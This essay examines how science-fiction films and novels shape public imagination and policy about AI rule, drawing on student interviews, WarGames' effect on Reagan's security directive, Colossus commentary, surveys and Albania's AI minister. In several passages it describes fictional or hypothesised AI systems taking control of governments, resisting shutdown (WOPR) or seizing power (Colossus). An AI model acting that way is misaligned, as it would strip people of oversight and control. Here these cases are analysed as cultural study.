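Experiments assign material at random, so people's existing opinions can't determine what they see. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read about AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box of dangers, and some also saw pictures. Pictures of menacing film AIs had no effect by themselves, but people who saw them alongside the warning about dangers supported AI least. A still picture is a poor substitute for a film, but the result suggests that fictional AIs like Skynet, the computer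 in the *Terminator* films, reduce support for AI only when an argument accompanies them.

### What students can imagine and what they expect

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) distinguishes *imagination*, what people can envision, from *expectation*, what they think likely. A person can describe a robot dictatorship in detail yet think it very unlikely, or expect AI to do a lot of good yet have little idea what a good future would look like. Most earlier studies of science fiction asked whether it makes people afraid, so they don't show whether it limits the futures people can think of.

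Vicsek and Pinter interviewed sixty students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They left out students of science and engineering and anyone working in IT, because they wanted people without expert knowledge. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024 and 2025. Each student had to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, without worrying about how likely it was. In another part of the interview, the students said what they thought would really happen.

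Students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people no longer being needed, and many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third used a title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. One described a war in which robots might rule "at a kind of dictatorship level", then said this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know.

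The students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would cook and wash up. The most common theme was an easier life, and most of these futures resembled the present with more convenient appliances. Only a few students mentioned a hopeful example from science fiction. Their examples were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which is really a utopia. More than half of the sixty students said the bad future was easier to talk about.

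Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think the students wanted good futures but lacked stories to build them from. Films had given the students plots, turning points and familiar characters for bad futures, but nothing comparable existed for good ones. One student said that happy, satisfied people offer less potential for drama.

The films influenced even people who hadn't seen them. Forty-five of the sixty students didn't like science fiction, but fifty brought it up without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This is a problem for surveys that sort people by how much science fiction they watch, because people who never watch it may have absorbed the same plots from jokes and memes.

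The students could picture an uprising, but that didn't lead them to expect one. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Nearly everyone else believed it exaggerates problems that could occur in a milder form. They typically put the very bad futures one or two hundred years away. A few had reacted against its pessimism and become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

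The students in the later interviews relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. This fits the idea of synthetic experience quite well, since fiction seems to matter less once people have real experience. But using a chatbot to write an essay doesn't show people what it is like to be governed by one, so films may influence how they picture machine rule for longer than they influence other views of AI.

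### How much the films explain

The difference between the students' good and bad futures is convincing, but its cause is less certain. Bad futures may be easier to describe, whatever the subject. Most people asked to describe the worst possible holiday could probably list a missed flight, a flooded hotel and a stolen passport, but they would describe the best one as sunny and relaxing. Vicsek and Pinter could test this by asking the same students for good and bad futures of a subject with far fewer famous films, such as farming. If the gap were just as large, AI films would explain little of it.

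The researchers compared how vividly each student described the two futures, but they don't publish a count or score showing the size of the gap. They acknowledge that their sample is small, young, educated and from one city. They think the pattern may extend further because Hungarian students know the same Hollywood films as people elsewhere, and no student mentioned any Hungarian science fiction.

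The students' bad futures often involve robots conquering people, but rarely people inviting a machine to rule. One student mentioned *WALL-E*, in which people sit about while robots do everything for them, and worried that we would no longer be useful, a concern close to Williamson's subject. Otherwise, the students seem to know rule by machine mainly as something that happens after a war.

Nobody Vicsek and Pinter quote says who would be in charge in the good futures. One student imagined an almost idyllic life with robots that are "there to serve and help us", which is very nearly the humanoids' motto. A student who pictures tyranny as an army of robots, and happiness as robots that look after everybody, has no obvious reason to distrust the free trial the humanoids offer Underhill.

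One student came closer to describing a slow handover, without referring to a film. He wanted positive utopias because otherwise only the technology would advance and "we're just constantly adapting to it".

### The claimed political consequences

Vicsek and Pinter argue that the imagination gap weakens democracy because people who can't picture a good future with AI can't debate which one they want or press for it, which reduces politics to preventing harm. They also suspect that dramatic dangers in the distant future draw attention away from nearer ones, such as biased programs and lost jobs. People may also dismiss a serious concern about AI because it sounds like the plot of a film.

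The last of these has some support from earlier research. According to Pintér, Kitzinger studied British debates about new technology and found that scientists used science fiction as an "alibi". They blamed the public's worries on films and so didn't have to answer them. In focus groups she ran with Hughes, people often mentioned science fiction jokingly or critically, and used it to illustrate a view they held for other reasons. An official who hears a citizen mention *The Terminator* may therefore be wrong to think the film caused the citizen's objection.

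The rest is a reasonable argument, but the interviews don't test it. Vicsek and Pinter didn't measure whether students with fuller hopes were more politically active, or whether groups with a shared vision reached better decisions. People have also achieved a good deal by agreeing only on what they want to avoid. Campaigners against child labour in factories, for example, didn't need to agree on what makes a happy childhood.

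The claim about distraction also depends on which dangers really are distant, which neither a film nor an interview about imagination can settle. The students put machine rule a century or more away, and Vicsek and Pinter also treat it as remote. Kokotajlo and the other forecasters behind *AI 2027* would reply that it could arrive within years and that the students are wrong to feel safe.

In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts interviewed by Chubb, Reed and Cowling also complain about missing stories, and say that popular tales of superintelligence distract the public from what AI can do now. One said that the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the danger easy to talk about but don't prove that it is the greatest one. Chubb and her colleagues want more realistic stories, while Vicsek and Pinter want more hopeful ones with enough detail for people to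 debate.

They recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, for stories about a plausible good world in 2045. They warn that hopeful visions can serve technology firms or the wealthy, and want people with less power to have a real say in them.

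Hopeful stories carry a risk too. Banks's Culture novels describe the kind of detailed, attractive future that the students lacked, and in it machines run nearly everything. A student who read them would have a much better idea of what to hope for, but she might also come to think of rule by kind machines as the natural form of a good society. Researchers could test whether novels have this effect.

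### Testing stories of rule by AI

None of these studies tests a story in which people let an AI govern them. Jones and Paris used stories about human tyrants, and Young and Carpenter asked about weapons. Pollsters have asked people about government by AI, but a poll by itself can't show how a novel affected their answers.

The nearest attempt in Pintér's review is by Kumar and Rukmini, who had 128 engineering students watch science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Almost half then said that a technological takeover was realistic. But as Pintér points out, the researchers didn't report what the students had thought beforehand, so just as many might have said this anyway. The review also covers Burgess, a legal scholar who suggests that fictional fears of AI holding constitutional power could change how people understand the rule of law, but nobody has tested this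 either.

Pintér, who also worked on the Budapest interviews, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects depend heavily on the person and the setting. He finds few experiments and a lack of studies that follow people over a long period.

A better experiment could randomly assign participants to five groups. The first would read a short story about a city that lets an AI run its budget, police and courts. The AI governs well, and the residents have no way to remove it. The second would read the same story, except that residents can vote the AI out every year, which would show whether readers care about being able to take power back. The third would read the original story with a committee of human experts in place of the AI. If that version put readers off just as much, their objection would be to concentrated power and not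 to machines. The fourth group would read about an AI that takes the city by force, and the fifth would read something unrelated of the same length.

The questions afterwards should be specific. Researchers could ask whether an AI should have the final say over taxes or prison sentences, whether a council should be able to cancel the arrangement, and whether one company or committee should control the most capable AI. They could also show participants invented news reports, some about machines attacking people and others about officials who can no longer do their jobs without an AI, and ask which should worry the council. This would directly test whether stories of uprisings make people overlook a gradual handover.

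Participants should answer similar questions a few weeks before they read the story, in what looks like a separate survey, and again a month or two after they read it. They should also say how absorbed they were in the story, since an effect found mainly among absorbed readers would support the theory of transportation.

If answers about AI vary about as much as answers about rebellion did in Jones and Paris's research, the experiment would need about 270 readers of each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of six points out of 100. To detect a difference of three points, it would need more than a thousand readers of each version, or more than five thousand in total for five versions.

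Even this couldn't test cultivation, which is supposed to take years. Researchers might persuade book clubs to accept randomly chosen reading lists, then question the members every few months. Some members would drop out, and others would also watch films. All of them would be using real AI systems, and the later interviews in Budapest suggest that this would compete with the novels' influence.

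## How the stories are used in public debate, and what people say about rule by AI

After President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* (1983), a film about a machine in charge of missiles, his government reviewed the security of its computers.

### Reagan's question

In the film, engineers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, replace reluctant missile officers with a computer called WOPR. David Lightman, a Seattle schoolboy, connects to WOPR by mistake while trying to reach a games company by telephone, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR can't tell the game from a real war and tries to win it. Nobody can shut the computer down, because that would launch every missile. David and Stephen Falken, an early AI researcher, get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then gives back control of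 the missiles, which few machines in these stories do.

Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and archive documents to reconstruct Reagan's response to *WarGames*. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day, a date confirmed by the Reagan Library's list of his screenings. The following Wednesday, he met his advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and described the plot in detail, while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies led to NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications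 and computers.

Vessey could answer quickly because a few specialists had worried about the problem for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and look through its secret files. Ware had also helped to design the software for NORAD's real computer. When the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him whether their hero could plausibly dial into it, he told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. The film later brought the risk Ware had described to a president's attention.

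But "something like this" could refer to any of several things in *WarGames*. Vessey's staff took Reagan to be asking about hackers. Mark Weinberg, an aide who watched hundreds of films with Reagan, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that the danger of launching missiles by accident stayed with the President. Weinberg knew of no other film that affected Reagan's thinking in office, though he thinks this one reinforced a fear Reagan already had. The film can't have given Reagan the idea for a missile shield, because he had announced that plan three months before the screening.

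### What the documents support

An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA routing slip dated 7 September 1983. On the slip, a CIA official says that a member of the National Security Council's staff has convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications policy. The group first met on 29 August. The official adds that including computers significantly changes the policy's scope, and that the role it gives the National Security Agency (NSA) is controversial.

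Officials added computers to the policy within three months of Reagan's question, which fits Kaplan's account. But none of the draft, the slip or the published text of the final directive mentions the film. Officials revising a 1977 policy might well have added computers anyway, because government offices were buying them fast.

The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials also held hearings on computer security in the autumn of 1983. Its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), called for national policies to protect critical systems. Congress's auditors later testified, in GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), that the directive broadly matched the subcommittee's recommendations. So the country might have got a similar policy without *WarGames*, though perhaps later and with less interest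 from the President.

Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer network in the country, including business and personal ones. The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is more limited. It lets the NSA's director examine government systems, but directs the government only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private firms. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, still objected, because the law barred the NSA from spying on Americans. Congress passed a law he sponsored that overrode the directive. Elected representatives had used an ordinary vote to take back powers that a president gave a secretive agency for the sake of safety, which nobody manages in any of the novels.

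*WarGames* did affect policy, but the published directive is about interception and break-ins. It doesn't cover whether a computer should control missiles, although David could do so much harm in the film only because the engineers had already replaced the officers with a computer.

### *Colossus* in 2026

Three people who wrote about *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 2026 found different warnings in it. The first, Keith Roysdon, was prompted by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. On 8 September, Coxon posted that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Roysdon quotes him in *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (CrimeReads, December 2026) and suggests that it is a good time to look back at the film.

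Roysdon picks out a shot, only a few seconds long, of a boy wearing a T-shirt with Colossus's logo. The boy is in a crowd that has gathered to hear the computer announce the future of mankind. Roysdon notes that somebody must be making these shirts and that people are buying them. He worries here about the public, who have become fans of the machine before it has finished taking control.

Coxon accused private companies of racing to build a dangerous machine, whereas in the film a president wants the machine and the trouble comes from what he lets it control. Coxon's post, as Roysdon quotes it, draws on three years of research at the two companies and doesn't mention a film.

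O'Keefe comes closest to treating the handover as the mistake, in *Weather Watch*, a column in California's *Crescenta Valley Weekly*. She wrote about the film that April after a reader telephoned to recommend it. In the film, the President says Colossus will relieve him and his successors of difficult decisions about war, and he borrows Harry Truman's motto to say that the buck now stops with the computer. O'Keefe thinks a president who doesn't want that responsibility is himself a warning sign.

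She also blames the smugness of Forbin's team, and hears the same mixture of promises and warnings from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. She is most frightened when Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to love it, which she takes to mean that the machine wants to be loved. But Colossus only predicts that people will love it, and a ruler can find being loved useful without caring about it for its own sake.

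In a letter to the *Arizona Daily Star*, Joubert (2026) remembers seeing the film at a drive-in in 1970, when she had just finished computer programming school. In her summary, she blames the machine, which links up with its Soviet counterpart and develops its own agenda. But she also asks how a novelist could see the problem when "the programmers and scientists didn't".

Some experts saw the danger before the stories appeared. In 1965, a year before Jones's novel, the mathematician I. J. Good published a paper about machines that would design ever better machines, and he wasn't sure that people could keep them under control. Ware warned about networks sixteen years before *WarGames* opened, but he had difficulty getting anyone in power to listen until the film drew their attention to the problem.

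### Asking people about government by AI

Columnists and letter writers chose to speak up, so a survey gives a broader view. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 396 American voters and 118 AI researchers in October 2023. One of the eighteen scenarios was a dystopia in which, within ten or twenty years, a very advanced AI would push aside the world's governments and set up "a form of government that is not acceptable to the majority of humanity". The examples given included constant surveillance, extreme poverty and a ban on religion. Respondents rated the scenario's likelihood on a slider from 0 to 100 percent, then its impact on a slider from negligible to catastrophic.

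The researchers grouped a government takeover by AI with the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Voters and experts both thought these three disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms, such as lost privacy, but considerably worse. Voters thought the three disasters were more likely than experts did. People who gave a government takeover by AI a high impact score also tended to give the collapse of civilisation a high one. The correlation was 0.74 among voters and 0.81 among experts, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

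The question presents rule by AI as a takeover followed by a government that most people reject, so the answers are weak evidence that Americans see rule by AI in general as a kind of apocalypse. Someone who would happily live under Shusterman's Thunderhead had no way to say so. The experts may also be untypical, since the researchers emailed 8,000 of them and only 120 agreed to take part.

An earlier poll did ask about acceptance and got a very different answer. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national parliament members and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. About 51 percent of Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of people in Britain were against. These answers are old and predate ChatGPT.

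They also agreed to give an AI only some of the seats, so human members could outvote it, and a later parliament could presumably take the seats back. This arrangement is much closer to the Culture, where machines vote alongside people, than to *Colossus*. The question didn't say who would program the AI, which is a central issue in *This Perfect Day*.

Neither result shows that anyone answered as they did because of a film or novel. Spaniards who want to replace politicians with software, for example, may be tired of politicians.

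### Albania's AI minister

People gained a real case to argue about in September 2025, when Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI system shown on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people get official documents. Rama called it the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption.

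The idea is attractive because officials can take bribes or favour their relatives, and a computer has no relatives to favour. The opposition called Diella's appointment unconstitutional. A week later, opposition members protested loudly when the government played a video of Diella addressing parliament. In the video, the avatar said that it was there to help people, not to replace them.

The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Legally, then, Rama has given up little power. He is an elected politician with a new tool, and voters can remove him if they dislike how he uses it. But calling the tool a minister could make it harder to see who is responsible. A builder who loses a contract can ask a human minister for reasons and suspect him of favouritism. If the government tells her that an impartial machine rejected her bid, she needs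 to know who chose its criteria, who supplied its data and who can overrule it.

Wei hid behind Uni by pretending to be dead, whereas everyone in Albania knows who appointed Diella. In both cases, though, the public is promised that a decision will be clean because no person made it. People still decide what the machine should look for, so keeping that promise depends on the checks on those people.

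### Whether a story can be evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", he objected to treating *The Terminator* as evidence about AI. He had noticed that people discussing AI cite such films as if they were historical cases. Nobody claims that the events happened, but people still use the film in place of a real example.

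Yudkowsky complains that writers choose events because they make a good story. A forecaster can put the chance of an uprising at ten percent, but a film has to show it or leave it out. He also complains that people start from the film and adjust, perhaps by saying that real machines will be less violent, when they should have started somewhere else. Even someone who thinks the film is silly may therefore limit the discussion to the subject it raised. For example, a council deciding whether an AI should draft its budget could spend the evening on whether the AI will turn on them, without discussing whether anyone will still know how to draft a budget in ten years.

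O'Keefe makes the mistake he describes when she writes that people who love science fiction "know full well how it can end", since they know only how some screenwriters ended it. People are also easily impressed by a 1970 film that resembles the news, because the stories that don't resemble it have been forgotten. For example, nobody writes essays about how Edmond Hamilton's 1926 story of a metal brain and its three-hundred-foot giants warned us.

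The usual defence of fiction is that it works as a rehearsal. A fire drill can reveal that the back door is locked, even though it isn't evidence that the building will burn down. *AI 2027* defends its scenario in a similar way, comparing it to military rehearsals of a war over Taiwan. Yudkowsky's point about probability doesn't defeat this defence, because a rehearsal needs only a situation that could happen. But the rehearsal is useful only if someone later checks the problems it suggests.

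Reagan did more or less what a defender of fiction would want. After seeing the film, he asked whether hackers could get into NORAD instead of announcing that they could, and Vessey found out. If Vessey had reported that the real computer had no outside line, the film would have been wrong about this and the matter could have ended there.

But Yudkowsky's second complaint applies even here, because a rehearsal can expose problems only in the scenarios somebody thought to try. The film had a hacker in it, so the government looked for hackers. The House subcommittee found that the press had concentrated on hackers too, and that the greatest threat came from staff whose jobs gave them access to the computers.

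### When a forecast works like a plot

Nonfiction about AI can also limit the questions people ask. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) attributes this danger to *sociotechnical imaginaries*, the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of the future that technology will bring. The paper compares three manifestos. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. Another is by Marc Andreessen, an investor who thinks technology and free markets will solve every material problem. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with AI's harm to marginalised people and defends the right to refuse to build a system.

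Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three, despite their differences, present the future as nearly settled unless people adopt the remedy each one proposes. This narrows a government's choices. A minister has little reason to consider pilot schemes or a complaints procedure if he or she believes the only alternatives are a worldwide halt and extinction, and little reason to regulate if he or she believes regulation means stagnation.

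They also note that Andreessen's manifesto associates critics of technology with outdated tropes such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. This is much like the "alibi" that Kitzinger found among British scientists, since people can use a film to dismiss a worry as well as to spread it.

The evidence that these stories influence governments is weaker than the argument that they do. Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse one text from each camp, then find similar assumptions in official policy. For example, an American executive order of 2023 used the amount of computing power behind a model as a trigger for regulation, as if danger simply grew with size. But they say they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or something else. Nobody has yet interviewed the officials to find out. Oldenburg and Papyshev also accuse Tegmark and Bostrom of sidelining democratic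 debate, which is a little hard on Tegmark, since he did ask thousands of people which future they wanted.

They recommend what they call pragmatic governance, in which governments try policies on a small scale, watch the results, listen to the people affected and correct what went wrong. Their model is the American nuclear regulator, which updated its rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. This approach would suit a revocable handover well. For example, a town could let an AI set its bus timetable for a year, collect complaints, and go back to the old system if too many people missed their train connections.

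Oldenburg and Papyshev's advice would not have helped with Colossus, because the government could not recover from its first serious mistake. They acknowledge that many people who fear an AI catastrophe think there would be no second chance. They reply that most failures so far have been small and visible, but they leave the question open. A government that took their advice would still need to know, before starting a trial, that it could end the trial.

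Being able to end a trial may not be enough either. In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan lost its surveillance feeds after the one-day trial, as agreed, but its results had already made Senator Garrison want to buy it.
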